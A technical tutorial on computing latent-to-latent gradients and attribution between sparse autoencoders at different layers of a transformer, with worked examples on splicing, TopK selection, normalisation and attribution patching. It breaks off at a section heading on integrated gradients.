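# Gradients and attribution between sparse autoencoder latents in different layers

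## Latents, layers and the question a gradient answers

A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activations of a language model. It rewrites each activation, a vector of hundreds or thousands of numbers that mean little individually, as a short list of active units, called latents. Many latents stand for something a person can recognise, such as plural nouns, the word "panic" or the start of a relative clause. Researchers usually train a separate autoencoder for each layer, so they get one list per layer but no account of how the latents in an early layer produced those in a later one. A gradient between latents helps show this connection by measuring how much a latent in a later layer would change, on a given text, if a latent in an earlier layer became slightly more active. Researchers compute these gradients for many pairs of latents and draw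 them as arrows in diagrams that trace a model's path from a prompt to its next word.

### The residual stream

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector, called an embedding, for each token. A stack of layers then updates these vectors. After the last layer, a linear map turns the vector at the last position into a score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary, and the logits give the probabilities for the next token.

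A useful picture of the middle part comes from Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. Each token position carries a running vector, the residual stream. No layer overwrites it. A layer reads from the stream, computes something and adds the result back, so the stream at any depth is simply the embedding plus everything that earlier layers have added. The layers come in blocks, each with an attention layer followed by an MLP layer (short for multilayer perceptron). At token position $t$ one block does this:

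$$x_t^{\text{after}} = x_t + \text{attn}_t + \text{mlp}_t$$

The attention layer is the only part that moves information between token positions. It has several heads that work in parallel. Each head computes weights $A_{ts}$, its attention pattern, which determine how much position $t$ takes from each position $s$. It then adds $\sum_s A_{ts} W_O W_V x_s$ to the stream at $t$, where $W_V$ and $W_O$ are learned matrices. The MLP layer works on each position separately and is nonlinear, so doubling its input does not in general double its output.

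Because layers only add to the residual stream, a direction that layer 2 writes is still there at layer 10 unless a layer in between cancels it. An early latent can therefore affect a late one directly through the stream, through an MLP layer that transforms it, or through an attention head that copies it from another token. Several of these routes may operate at once.

### Sparse autoencoders

Individual neurons would be the obvious units for describing what goes on in a network, but they often make poor ones. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, describe a neuron in an image-recognition network that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. A sparse autoencoder looks for better units, and it looks among directions in the activation space rather than among single neurons. In the form that Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, use,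 it splits an activation $x$ as follows:

$$x = \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i + b + \varepsilon(x)$$

Here $f_i(x)$ is the activation of latent $i$, which is zero for nearly all latents on any one token. The vector $d_i$ is the latent's decoder direction, the direction it adds to the reconstruction when it is active. The bias $b$ is a constant vector, and $\varepsilon(x)$ is the reconstruction error, the part of the activation that the latents fail to reproduce. This error is large enough to matter. In the autoencoders of Marks and colleagues, it accounted for between 1 and 15 per cent of the variance, and the model still uses any information it contains.

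The activations $f_i(x)$ come from an encoder. Each latent has an encoder direction $e_i$, and the encoder takes the inner product of that direction with the activation and adds a constant $c_i$:

$$p_i = e_i \cdot x + c_i, \qquad f_i(x) = \sigma(p_i)$$

The number $p_i$ is the latent's preactivation. Some autoencoders subtract a bias from $x$ before computing it. Each latent has one vector for reading and one for writing, and the two can differ. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) initialize the two vectors to be equal and let them diverge during training.

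The function $\sigma$ keeps the list of active latents short. *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum et al., 2024) compares three versions of it. ReLU keeps every positive preactivation and sets the rest to zero. JumpReLU keeps a preactivation only if it exceeds a positive threshold, which is learned separately for each latent. TopK keeps the $k$ largest preactivations and sets the rest to zero. If three latents have preactivations of 3.0, 0.4 and −1.2, ReLU leaves the first two active. JumpReLU with a threshold of 0.5 leaves only the first, as does TopK with $k = 1$. Under TopK, the second latent would stay at zero even with a preactivation of 2.9, because TopK selects latents by rank and the first would still be larger.

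Training minimizes reconstruction error. A ReLU autoencoder also needs a penalty on the sum of the latent activations, and a JumpReLU autoencoder needs a penalty on the number of active latents. A TopK autoencoder needs neither because $k$ sets the number of active latents directly. The dictionaries are large. A public set of TopK autoencoders for Pythia-70M, a small research model, has 32,768 latents per layer, of which 16 are active at each position. Gao and colleagues trained an autoencoder with 16 million latents on GPT-4.

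Many papers use "feature" where others use "latent". In *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026) draw a useful distinction between the two. A latent is a learned component, an encoder-decoder pair. A feature is a property of the model's representations or behaviour, which a latent may capture well, badly or only in part.

### What a list of latents leaves open

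Suppose that on the prompt "The teachers", the autoencoder at layer 2 has an active latent for plural nouns, and the one at layer 4 has an active latent for contexts where a plural verb should follow. The second latent might be active because of the first, but the cause might also be another latent at layer 2, the reconstruction error there, or an attention head that carried information over from "The". We can't tell which from the lists of active latents at the two layers, because they look the same in each case.

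Similar meanings don't establish that one latent affects another. Balcells, Lerner and colleagues (2024), in *Evolution of SAE Features Across Layers in LLMs*, found a chain of latents for panic and fear, one in each of the first six layers of GPT-2 small, that fire almost identically. An early layer probably wrote a direction into the residual stream, and each later autoencoder found it again. Laptev, Balagansky and colleagues (2025), in *Analyze Feature Flow to Enhance Interpretation and Steering in Language Models*, match latents between layers by the similarity of their weight vectors, which works well for such chains but less well for latents that a layer computes afresh. Droste, Adriano and colleagues (2026), in *Where Decoder Cosine Similarity Fails for SAE Feature Flow Discovery*, point out that the angle between two decoder directions gives no information about whether the latents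 are active on the same tokens or whether one changes the other. Two latents can also jointly activate a third that neither closely resembles, if their combined contribution pushes the stream into the region where the third fires.

Joint firing and similar direction are separate properties. Suvorikova and colleagues prove that two latents at the same place in a model can share a decoder direction and never fire together, or always fire together and write in perpendicular directions, with perfect reconstruction either way. Joint firing also does not imply causation. Balcells and colleagues measured how often latents in adjacent layers fire together, using correlation and three related statistics, and they state that none of these can show that an earlier latent contributes to a later one. For example, a latent for plural nouns and a later latent for schools may both fire on "teachers" simply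 because both depend on that token. Balcells and colleagues do consider it more plausible that the earlier latent drives the later one when the two correlate closely, which seems reasonable but is unproven.

More data of the same kind may not help. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) proves that if an intervention pushes the activations in a direction along which the observed ones never vary, the observations are compatible with any value for the estimated effect, whether positive, negative or zero. This is because models that agree on everything observed can still respond differently to the push. Learning what depends on what requires looking at the model's computation as well as its activations.

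### Gradient, attribution, intervention, circuit

The vocabulary for this is easiest to learn on one example, which Marks and colleagues use as well. Two prompts, "The teacher" and "The teachers", differ only in number. The score is the difference between two log-probabilities for the next word:

$$m = \log P(\text{are}) - \log P(\text{is})$$

A positive $m$ means the model favours "are". The numbers below are invented. Let $u$ be the plural-noun latent at layer 2, with activation 0 on "The teacher" and 2.0 on "The teachers". Let $v$ be the plural-verb latent at layer 4, with activation 1.5 on "The teachers".

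A gradient is a rate of change at a point. If raising $u$ from 2.00 to 2.01 on the prompt "The teachers" raises $v$ from 1.500 to 1.505, the gradient of $v$ with respect to $u$ on that prompt is 0.5. The gradient may differ on another text, where the attention patterns and active neurons are different.

An attribution turns the rate into an estimated contribution, usually by multiplying it by the activation or by a change in the activation. Here 0.5 times 2.0 gives 1.0, so $u$ contributes an estimated 1.0 of the 1.5 units of $v$. When the gradient is multiplied by the activation, a latent with a steep gradient but no activation has an estimated contribution of zero.

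In an intervention, a researcher changes an internal value and reruns the rest of the model. To switch $u$ off, the researcher subtracts 2.0 times its decoder direction from the residual stream at layer 2 and recomputes the later layers. Suppose $v$ falls from 1.5 to 0.7. The true effect is then a drop of 0.8, whereas the attribution predicted a drop of 1.0. The two differ because the layers in between are not linear, so a slope measured at 2.0 may not hold all the way down to 0. The most common intervention takes the replacement value from a run on a different prompt. It is usually called activation patching, though Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, note that the literature also calls it interchange intervention, causal tracing and resample ablation.

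The indirect effect of an internal value is the change in the output score that such a replacement brings about. Marks and colleagues write it as

$$\text{IE} = m\big(x_{\text{clean}} \mid \text{do}(a = a_{\text{patch}})\big) - m(x_{\text{clean}})$$

where $a$ is the value in question, $a_{\text{patch}}$ is what it would be on the other prompt, and "do" marks a value that the experimenter has set by force. Say $m$ is −3 on "The teacher", which makes "is" about twenty times as likely as "are". Setting $u$ to 2.0, its value on "The teachers", moves $m$ to −1. The indirect effect of $u$ is +2. The word "indirect" refers to the route: the change of prompt acts on the output by way of $u$, while everything else that feeds into the layers after $u$ stays as it was on "The teacher". Where there is no second prompt, the usual replacement value is zero.

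A circuit is a part of the model's computation that researchers pick out to explain some behaviour. Olah and colleagues defined it as a subgraph made up of a set of features and the weighted edges between them in the original network. A very small circuit would consist of the token "teachers", the latents $u$ and $v$, the preference for "are" over "is", and the edges joining them.

Interventions give the true answer, but researchers use gradients to save computation. Each intervention needs its own run through the later layers, and there are very many candidate pairs of latents. Li (2026) explains in *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* that running the model again is exact for one intervention, while a graph of derivatives gives an approximate answer for all of them at once.

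### Three gradients and where they came from

Research on sparse autoencoders uses gradients in three places, and papers do not always say which they mean.

The token-to-latent gradient is the derivative of a latent with respect to an input token's embedding, and it helps find the words in a prompt that activated the latent. *A Monosemantic Attribution Framework for Stable Interpretability in Clinical Neuroscience* (2026) computes it with the chain rule, multiplying the derivative of the latent with respect to the hidden activation by the derivative of that activation with respect to the embedding.

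The latent-to-output gradient measures how a score such as $m$ responds to a small change in a latent's activation. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) counts a latent as a positive contributor on an example if the latent is active and this gradient is large and positive. It treats high-scoring latents as candidates to check by patching or ablation (removing a component), since a gradient describes only the effect of small changes around the point where it is computed.

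The rest of this discussion is about the latent-to-latent gradient, which connects $u$ to $v$. It depends on the direction $u$ writes in, how the intervening layers transform a small change in that direction, and the direction $v$ reads from. The other two gradients matter mostly at the ends of a circuit, where it starts from the prompt tokens and where it reaches the model's output.

Gradient attribution predates current language models. Gao and colleagues trace it to work by Baehrens and colleagues in 2010 and Simonyan and colleagues in 2013. Simonyan and colleagues took the derivative of an image classifier's score with respect to each pixel and displayed the result as a map of the pixels that mattered, a method known as gradient saliency. The map covers only the input, not the computation between the input and the score.

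In 2022, Nanda proposed in *Attribution Patching* that gradients with respect to a model's internal activations could be used to approximate activation patching. The method uses two forward passes, one for each prompt, to get the activations, and one backward pass to get the gradient of the score with respect to every activation. Multiplying each gradient by the difference between the two prompts' activations estimates the effect of every possible patch. Nanda offered this as a way to generate hypotheses for testing with more rigorous methods. In *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023) extended the method from the parts of a model to the connections between them. They scored every edge between attention heads and MLP layers and kept the highest-scoring edges as the circuit.

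Their edges still connected whole components, each of which may do many unrelated things. Over the same period, dictionary learning, the family of methods that includes sparse autoencoders, was scaled from small models to GPT-4 and provided finer units. Marks and colleagues combined the two lines of work by treating latents and reconstruction errors as nodes in the model's own computation, so that the derivative of one latent with respect to another is well defined. They called the results sparse feature circuits. Later researchers replaced the autoencoders with transcoders, sparse models that predict an MLP layer's output from its input, to remove the nonlinear MLP layers from the path between two latents.

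## Computing the gradient from one latent to another

The chain rule gives the derivative of one latent with respect to another. Computing it in software takes some care, because the obvious way of inserting an autoencoder into a model produces a gradient of exactly zero.

### The formula

Write $x$ for the residual stream at the upstream layer and $y$ for the stream at the downstream layer. Latent $i$ of the upstream autoencoder has activation $f_i$ and decoder direction $d_i$. Latent $j$ of the downstream autoencoder has encoder direction $e_j$, preactivation $p_j = e_j \cdot y + c_j$ and activation $g_j = \sigma(p_j)$. A small increase $\delta$ in $f_i$ reaches $g_j$ in four steps:

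1. The decoder adds $\delta\, d_i$ to the stream $x$.
2. The layers in between turn this into a change of $\delta\, J d_i$ in $y$, where $J$ is their Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of every component of $y$ with respect to every component of $x$.
3. The downstream encoder takes the inner product with $e_j$, so the preactivation changes by $\delta\, e_j^\top J d_i$.
4. The nonlinearity $\sigma$ lets the change through if latent $j$ is active and blocks it otherwise.

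Dividing by $\delta$ gives the latent-to-latent gradient:

$$\frac{\partial g_j}{\partial f_i} = \mathbf{1}[g_j > 0]\; e_j^\top J\, d_i$$

$\mathbf{1}[g_j>0]$ equals 1 if the latent is active and 0 if not. The constant $c_j$ drops out of the gradient because it does not vary with $f_i$, though it helps determine whether the latent is active. Li writes the product for all pairs as a matrix $W = EJD$, with the encoder directions as the rows of $E$ and the decoder directions as the columns of $D$. The same three factors appear in *CLT-Forge* (2026), a software library for attribution graphs, with a layer and a token position attached to each.

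The encoder and decoder directions are fixed once training ends. Only $J$ and the activity factor depend on the prompt. For a single block, in which the MLP layer reads the stream after the attention layer has added to it, the Jacobian factors as

$$J = (I + J_{\text{mlp}})(I + J_{\text{attn}}) = I + J_{\text{attn}} + J_{\text{mlp}} + J_{\text{mlp}}J_{\text{attn}}$$

The four terms correspond to four routes through a block: the residual stream alone, the attention layer alone, the MLP layer alone, and attention followed by the MLP. The Pythia models run attention and MLP in parallel on the same stream, so they lack the fourth route. With ten sequential blocks, the product expands into $4^{10}$ terms, about a million, and the gradient sums their contributions. The term $I$ contributes $e_j \cdot d_i$, which is the same on every prompt. Matching latents by their weight vectors uses this kind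 of quantity and ignores the rest of $J$.

The activity factor is the slope of $\sigma$, and it has the same form under ReLU, JumpReLU and TopK. But activations can also jump under JumpReLU and TopK. Derivatives can't describe these jumps, and those under TopK matter a good deal.

The size of a gradient also depends on how the latents are scaled. Doubling the length of a latent's decoder direction and halving its activation leaves the reconstruction unchanged but doubles the gradient with respect to that latent. Li avoids this ambiguity by keeping every decoder direction at length 1, as do Marks and colleagues. Without such a convention, a ranking of upstream latents by gradient depends partly on their arbitrary scales.

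### A worked example

In a two-dimensional example, the residual stream at the upstream layer is $x = (2, 0.5)$. Only one upstream latent is active, with activation 2 and decoder direction $(1, 0)$, and the autoencoder has no bias. Its reconstruction is therefore $(2, 0)$, and the reconstruction error is $(0, 0.5)$.

A single small MLP layer lies between the two autoencoders. It adds $0.5 \cdot \text{ReLU}(x_1 - 1)$ to the second component. Since $x_1 - 1$ is 1, the layer adds 0.5, and the downstream stream is $y = (2, 1)$. The downstream latent has encoder direction $(0.6, 0.8)$ and bias −0.5, so its preactivation is

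$$p = 0.6 \cdot 2 + 0.8 \cdot 1 - 0.5 = 1.5$$

This is positive, so under ReLU the latent is active and the activity factor is 1. Near this input the MLP's ReLU has slope 1, so raising $x_1$ by a small amount raises $y_1$ by the same amount and $y_2$ by half of it. This gives the Jacobian, and the gradient follows:

$$J = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0.5 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad J d = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 0.5 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad e^\top J d = 0.6 \cdot 1 + 0.8 \cdot 0.5 = 1.0$$

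Of this total, 0.6 comes directly through the residual stream and 0.4 comes through the MLP layer. If the upstream activation increases from 2 to 2.1, the stream at the downstream layer becomes $(2.1, 1.05)$ and the preactivation rises by 0.1 to 1.6. The ratio of the two increases is 1, which matches the total gradient.

On a different input, such as $x = (0.8, 0.5)$, the MLP's ReLU is off, so the lower left entry of $J$ is 0 and the gradient is 0.6.

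Real MLP layers have thousands of such switches, so a gradient might be useless a short distance from where it was measured. Farnik, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested this for single MLP layers in *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders*. They trained one autoencoder on the layer's input and another on its output, lowered an input latent by 1 (the median activation was 2.5) and recorded how much each output latent changed. In Pythia-410M, the gradient almost exactly predicted the size of the change for 97.7 per cent of 10 million pairs of active latents. When the relation between two latents was not linear, it often had the shape of a JumpReLU, flat up to a point and linear after it. This result is encouraging, but it probably overstates how well gradients predict changes. The autoencoders were trained with an extra penalty on large gradients, so for many pairs the gradient predicted almost no change,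 and ordinary autoencoders gave a smaller share of linear relations. The test also covered only one MLP layer at a time, with no attention in the path.

### Splicing the autoencoder into the model

Libraries such as PyTorch differentiate automatically. They record each operation of the forward pass and then apply the chain rule to the record in reverse. An ordinary run of the model has no $f_i$ in its record, because the model itself never computes one. The researcher has to put it there, by pausing the run at the upstream layer and replacing $x$ with the autoencoder's reconstruction plus the error. The sum equals the old $x$, so the model's output does not change. But the latents are now variables in the computation, and the software can differentiate with respect to them. In outline:

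```
x     = stream at the upstream layer, from a run on the prompt
f     = upstream latent activations of x, as a new variable
x_hat = upstream decoder applied to f
error = stop_gradient(x - x_hat)
y     = run the model on from (x_hat + error) to the downstream layer
p     = downstream preactivations of y

for each active downstream latent j at each position t:
    grad[t, j] = derivative of p[t, j] with respect to f
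```

Each turn of the loop costs one backward pass and returns the gradient for all upstream latents at all positions.

If the researcher leaves out the error and runs the rest of the model from the reconstruction alone, the gradient can be that of a somewhat different computation, because in a real model the missing part can switch neurons on or off and shift attention. In the example, the stream would start at $(2, 0)$ instead of $(2, 0.5)$, and the preactivation would be 1.1 instead of 1.5. The gradient would be unchanged there because the MLP depends only on $x_1$.

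The `stop_gradient` in the fourth line tells the software to use a value as it stands but to treat it as a constant when differentiating. Marks and colleagues explain why the error needs one. The natural way to get the error is to subtract the reconstruction $\hat{x}$ from $x$, and the spliced stream is then

$$\hat{x} + (x - \hat{x})$$

The reconstruction appears twice with opposite signs in $\hat{x} + (x - \hat{x})$. If the error is not frozen, increasing $f_i$ adds a multiple of $d_i$ to the reconstruction and subtracts the same multiple from the error, so the derivative is $d_i - d_i = 0$. In the example, raising the activation to 2.1 makes the reconstruction $(2.1, 0)$ and the error $(-0.1, 0.5)$, which still add up to $(2, 0.5)$, so nothing downstream changes. With the error frozen at $(0, 0.5)$, the stream correctly becomes $(2.1, 0.5)$ and the gradient is 1.0. The mistake is easy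 to notice because every gradient is zero.

Freezing the error causes a second problem that is harder to spot. Suppose the researcher also wants gradients for something earlier than the spliced layer, such as a latent two layers further up or an input token, and so keeps $f$ connected to the $x$ it came from. The spliced stream equals $x$, so its true derivative with respect to $x$ is the identity matrix. But the software now treats the error as constant, and the only connection left runs through the encoder and decoder:

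$$\frac{\partial x_{\text{spliced}}}{\partial x} = \sum_{i\ \text{active}} d_i\, e_i^\top \quad \text{instead of} \quad I$$

Here $e_i$ is the upstream latent's encoder direction. When the error is frozen, the backward pass omits the effect of any change in $x$ that doesn't alter the active latents. In the example, the true gradient of the downstream preactivation with respect to $x$ is $(1.0, 0.8)$. If the upstream latent's encoder direction is $(1, 0)$, the software returns $(1.0, 0)$, so an earlier component that writes to $x_2$ appears to have no effect on the downstream latent, even though the true gradient along $x_2$ is 0.8.

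Marks and colleagues repair this with a pass-through gradient. During the backward pass they take the gradient that arrives at the spliced stream and copy it unchanged to the original stream, bypassing the autoencoder. An equivalent trick, if $f$ is a new variable with no recorded connection to $x$, is to splice in

$$x + \hat{x} - \text{stopgrad}(\hat{x})$$

This has value $x$, derivative $I$ with respect to $x$, and derivative $d_i$ with respect to $f_i$, which is all the calculation needs.

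For a single pair of layers, a researcher can compute the gradient without splicing in autoencoders by running the unmodified model, backpropagating from $p_j$ to the stream $x$, and taking the inner product of the result with $d_i$. In the example, this gives $(1.0, 0.8) \cdot (1, 0) = 1.0$. Marks and colleagues mention this method but use splicing instead. Splicing is more useful when working with several autoencoders at once, because the researcher can hold chosen latents constant, for instance to remove paths through intermediate latents.

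A pass-through gradient can prevent a large loss of information in practice. Li compared two ways of predicting how zeroing one latent affects latents two blocks later. The first method predicted how the latents at the middle layer change, decoded that change into the residual stream, and carried it through the second block. The second method carried the upstream direction through both blocks in the residual stream and encoded only at the end. The first method had an error of 0.884 and the second 0.053, where 0 is exact and 1 is no better than predicting no change. The middle autoencoder's latents miss part of the change, so decoding them loses that part. Multiplying latent-to-latent gradients layer by layer is therefore a poor substitute for differentiating directly from the first latent to the last.

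### Inactive latents

A researcher can differentiate either the downstream latent's activation or its preactivation. For an active latent, the two gradients are equal under any of the three nonlinearities. For an inactive latent, the activation's gradient is zero, but the preactivation's gradient is still $e_j^\top J d_i$. Changing the downstream bias in the example from −0.5 to −2.5 lowers the preactivation to −0.5 and turns the latent off. Its activation then has gradient 0 with respect to the upstream latent, but its preactivation still has gradient 1.0, so raising the upstream activation by more than 0.5 would turn the downstream latent back on.

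The gradient of the preactivation is more useful than that of the activation for explaining why a latent did not activate. If an upstream latent keeps a downstream one below its threshold, the preactivation gradient is negative, but the activation gradient is zero. The drawback is that using preactivations gives many more gradients to examine, since nearly all latents are inactive on any given token, and most of those gradients are for latents far below their thresholds.

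The formula also gives a gradient for inactive upstream latents, because $J d_i$ is defined whether or not the latent is active. If the researcher plans to multiply the gradient by the latent's activation, they can drop inactive latents because these contribute nothing. If the researcher is comparing two prompts, the list has to include latents active on either prompt. For example, keeping only the latents active on "The teacher" when comparing it with "The teachers" would exclude the plural-noun latent, which explains the difference.

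Farnik and colleagues exclude inactive upstream latents by applying TopK to the upstream activations a second time, just before decoding. The second TopK leaves the activations unchanged but sets the gradient for every unselected latent to zero. They exclude these latents because raising one slightly above zero would leave $k+1$ latents active, which a TopK encoder could never produce.

### What TopK selection leaves out of the gradient

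Because TopK selects latents by rank, a small change upstream can swap one downstream latent for another. Suppose the downstream autoencoder in the example keeps only one latent, and a second latent has a preactivation of 1.45 that does not depend on the upstream latent. If the upstream activation falls from 2 to 1.9, the first latent's preactivation falls from 1.5 to 1.4, which matches the linear estimate from the gradient. But 1.4 is less than 1.45, so the encoder now selects the second latent. The first latent's activation drops from 1.5 to 0, and the second's rises from 0 to 1.45, whereas the linear estimate gives activations of 1.4 and 0.

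Li measured how often changing one upstream latent changes which latents the next layer's autoencoder selects, using five public pairs of TopK autoencoders for adjacent layers of small Pythia models. Zeroing the upstream latent changed the selection in 74 to 89 per cent of cases. When the selection changed, the latents entering or leaving it made up 73 to 84 per cent of the total change in activations, measured by squared length. Scaling the upstream latent to 0.9 of its value changed the selection in only 19 to 25 per cent of cases.

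Much of the error in the gradient's predictions comes from TopK itself. For one model and one pair of layers, both TopK and ReLU autoencoders are public. The usual gradient prediction for zeroing a latent had a median error of 0.794 with the TopK pair and 0.075 with the ReLU pair, on the same error scale as before. Latents in the ReLU pair also cross zero quite often, but ReLU is continuous there, so a latent that has just switched on still has a tiny activation.

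Li's remedy uses the preactivation gradients of all downstream latents, including the inactive ones. It adds the predicted change to every preactivation, then applies TopK again. This lowered the error of the TopK pair from 0.794 to 0.128. Li proves that the new prediction is exact if the layers in between respond linearly to the intervention, so any remaining error comes from nonlinearity in the model.

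But better predictions of the latents did not lead to better predictions of the model's behaviour. In a subject-verb agreement test on another of these pairs, Li wrote the predicted activations back into the model and measured its preference for the correct verb form. Selecting again gave a mean error of 0.285 logits, against 0.146 for the ordinary gradient prediction and 0.237 for predicting no change. When one latent replaces another, the decoded change is larger than the real change in the stream. In the model, the reconstruction error shifts to cancel the excess, but the test kept the old error in place. The result covers only one task and one pair of autoencoders, but it suggests that many of the jumps come from how the autoencoder represents the stream and have little to do with what the model computes. Selecting again is therefore less useful for predicting the model's output than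 for predicting which latents will be active.

### Token positions and normalisation

So far $x$ and $y$ have stood for the stream at a single token. In a prompt, every position has its own stream, and the Jacobian has a block $J_{ts}$ for the effect of position $s$ at the upstream layer on position $t$ at the downstream layer. In a model with causal attention, $J_{ts}$ is zero whenever $s$ comes after $t$. When $s$ comes before $t$, every path from $s$ to $t$ passes through at least one attention head. Li holds all other positions fixed and computes only the case $s = t$. This suits a study of adjacent layers but omits any effect a latent has on later tokens.

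A change in $x_s$ alters a head's output at $t$, $\sum_s A_{ts} W_O W_V x_s$, in two ways: it changes what the head copies from $s$, and it changes the attention weights $A_{ts}$ themselves. Automatic differentiation includes both unless told otherwise. If the researcher freezes the attention pattern, only the copying remains, and one head's share of the gradient between latents at different positions is

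$$A_{ts}\; e_j^\top W_O W_V\, d_i$$

If we ignore normalisation and any MLP layer in between, a head with an attention weight of 0.3 and an inner product of 2, for example, contributes 0.3 × 2 = 0.6.

Normalisation layers raise the same choice. Before an attention or MLP layer reads the stream, most transformers rescale it to a standard size. One common version, RMSNorm, divides $x$ by $r$, the root mean square of its components. Its full derivative, before any learned scaling, is

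$$\frac{1}{r}\left(I - \frac{x x^\top}{\lVert x \rVert^2}\right)$$

If the software treats $r$ as a constant, only $I/r$ is left. The second term removes the part of a change that lies along $x$, because the layer divides by the stream's length, so lengthening the stream doesn't change the output. For $x = (2, 0.5)$ and $d = (1, 0)$, the derivative of the normalised stream with respect to the latent is $(0.69, 0)$ with $r$ frozen, but the full derivative is $(0.04, -0.16)$. They differ this much because $d$ points almost exactly along $x$. In a stream with hundreds of dimensions and dozens of active latents, one latent usually accounts for much less of the total length, and the two derivatives are closer.

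The full derivative gives the effect of a very small intervention on the real model, while the frozen version describes a simplified model in which contributions add up. *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) trains autoencoders on the outputs of attention layers and uses the frozen version to trace a latent back through earlier tokens and layers. This is possible because, with attention patterns and normalisation frozen, upstream latents contribute linearly to a downstream one, including latents at other positions.

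*CLT-Forge* freezes all the nonlinearities, including the MLP layers, because its transcoder latents replace those layers. In the two-dimensional example, this would leave a gradient of 0.6, and the other 0.4 would have to appear as a path through a latent that replaces the MLP. Two papers can therefore report different gradients for the same pair of latents on the same prompt and both be correct, so a published edge is hard to interpret unless the paper states what was frozen.

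### Backward passes, forward passes and their cost

In Pythia-70M the residual stream has 512 dimensions, so the Jacobian $J$ for one pair of positions has 262,144 entries. Computing $e_j^\top J d_i$ doesn't require building this matrix, and can start with either $J d_i$ or $e_j^\top J$.

Reverse mode starts from the downstream latent. One backward pass computes the row vector $e_j^\top J$, whose inner product with each upstream decoder direction is the gradient of the downstream latent with respect to that upstream latent. In the example, $e_j^\top J = (1.0, 0.8)$, and its inner product with $d_i = (1, 0)$ is 1.0. Forward mode starts from the upstream latent and propagates its decoder direction $d_i$ through the layers alongside the ordinary computation. One such pass computes $J d_i$, whose inner product with each downstream encoder direction is the gradient of that downstream latent with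 respect to the upstream latent. In the example, $J d_i = (1, 0.5)$, and its inner product with $e_j = (0.6, 0.8)$ is again 1.0.

Reverse mode takes one pass per target latent, and forward mode takes one pass per source latent. Reverse mode is therefore better for finding which latents affect a particular target, and forward mode for finding which latents a particular source affects. Either kind of pass covers all the relevant token positions, and a backward pass can also record the gradient at each earlier layer.

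The same idea works for vector targets. A reconstruction error in Pythia-70M has 512 components, and differentiating each one separately would take 512 backward passes. Marks and colleagues need only the error's influence on an output score, so they use two backward passes. They first compute the gradient of the score with respect to the error, then take the inner product of that gradient with the error and differentiate the resulting number.

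Computing the full set of gradients is feasible because so few latents are active. GPT-2 small has a residual stream of 768 dimensions, so an autoencoder with 32 latents per dimension has 24,576 latents per layer, and two such layers have about 604 million pairs of latents between them. If 70 latents are active in each layer at each token, only 4,900 pairs remain for each pair of positions, fewer by a factor of more than 120,000. A prompt of 20 tokens has 210 pairs of positions in which the source does not come after the target, so there are about a million gradients in total. Reverse mode computes them in 1,400 backward passes, one for each of the 70 active target latents at each of the 20 positions.

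Farnik and colleagues had to reduce the computation further because they wanted gradients at every training step. Their penalty on large gradients is meant to produce autoencoders in which each output latent depends on few input latents. With about 32,000 latents on each side and 1,000 tokens in a batch, the complete set of gradients would have about a trillion entries. Keeping only the $k$ active latents on each side cut this by around six orders of magnitude. Automatic differentiation would still have needed $k$ backward passes, so they derived a formula by hand for the kind of MLP layer GPT-2 uses. The formula takes three matrix multiplications and a few elementwise operations. Training a pair of autoencoders with the penalty took 72 minutes on average, compared with 33 minutes for a single ordinary one.

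Gradients are not always faster than rerunning the model. Li timed both for one token position in a small model, with 16 active upstream latents and three interventions on each. On an A100, a data-centre GPU, forward-mode gradients followed by a new TopK selection took 10.3 milliseconds, while exact recomputation took 2.93. On an Apple M4, gradients became faster once there were 192 interventions to predict, but on the A100 they were still slower at 768. These runs covered a single block, which is about the easiest case for recomputation. Gradients also have the least advantage in forward mode, because rerunning the model with one upstream latent changed shows the effect on every downstream latent, including the effects of curvature and TopK selection. In reverse mode, a single backward pass can find what drives one downstream latent, which would otherwise take a separate rerun for each upstream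 latent.

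## From a gradient to an estimate of effect

A gradient describes the effect of a very small change in an upstream latent on a downstream one, but an explanation usually needs the effect of a large change, such as removing the upstream latent or giving it the value it takes on another prompt. Methods for estimating this effect from gradients differ in how much compute they need and in how accurate they are when the gradient changes between the upstream latent's original value and its new one.

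### Gradient times activation and attribution patching

Let $q(f)$ be some downstream quantity, such as a latent's preactivation or the output score $m$, when the upstream latent has activation $f$ and the rest of the stream at that layer stays fixed. Changing the activation from $f$ to $f'$ has the true effect $q(f') - q(f)$. The cheapest estimate assumes that the slope at $f$ holds the whole way:

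$$q(f') - q(f) \approx (f' - f)\, q'(f)$$

Removing the latent means setting $f' = 0$, so the estimate is $-f\,q'(f)$. Without the minus sign, this is gradient times activation, which estimates the latent's contribution. If $f'$ instead comes from a second prompt, the same formula gives Nanda's attribution patching.

In the two-dimensional example, the upstream latent has activation 2 and the gradient of the downstream preactivation is 1.0, so gradient times activation gives a contribution of 2.0. Removing the latent changes the stream from $(2, 0.5)$ to $(0, 0.5)$. The MLP neuron now receives $0 - 1 = -1$ and adds nothing, so the new preactivation is $0.6 \cdot 0 + 0.8 \cdot 0.5 - 0.5 = -0.1$. The preactivation falls by 1.6 rather than 2.0 because the neuron switches off when the latent's activation has fallen to 1, which reduces the gradient from 1.0 to 0.6. The downstream activation falls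 by only 1.5 because it cannot go below zero.

Attribution patching has the same weakness, and its estimate also depends on which prompt supplies the gradient. If the stream on a second prompt is $(0.8, 0.5)$, the latent's activation is 0.8 and the preactivation is 0.38. The true difference in preactivation between the prompts is 1.12. The gradient from the first prompt gives an estimate of $1.2 \cdot 1.0 = 1.2$, and the gradient from the second gives $1.2 \cdot 0.6 = 0.72$.

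Using zero or a second prompt as the baseline also changes what the score measures. A latent for nouns that has activation 3.0 on both "The teacher" and "The teachers" gets an attribution-patching score of zero, because an activation that stays the same can't explain why the model predicts different verbs. Its gradient times activation, which uses zero as the baseline, may still be large, because predicting any verb may depend on the information that the word is a noun.

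### Integrated gradients

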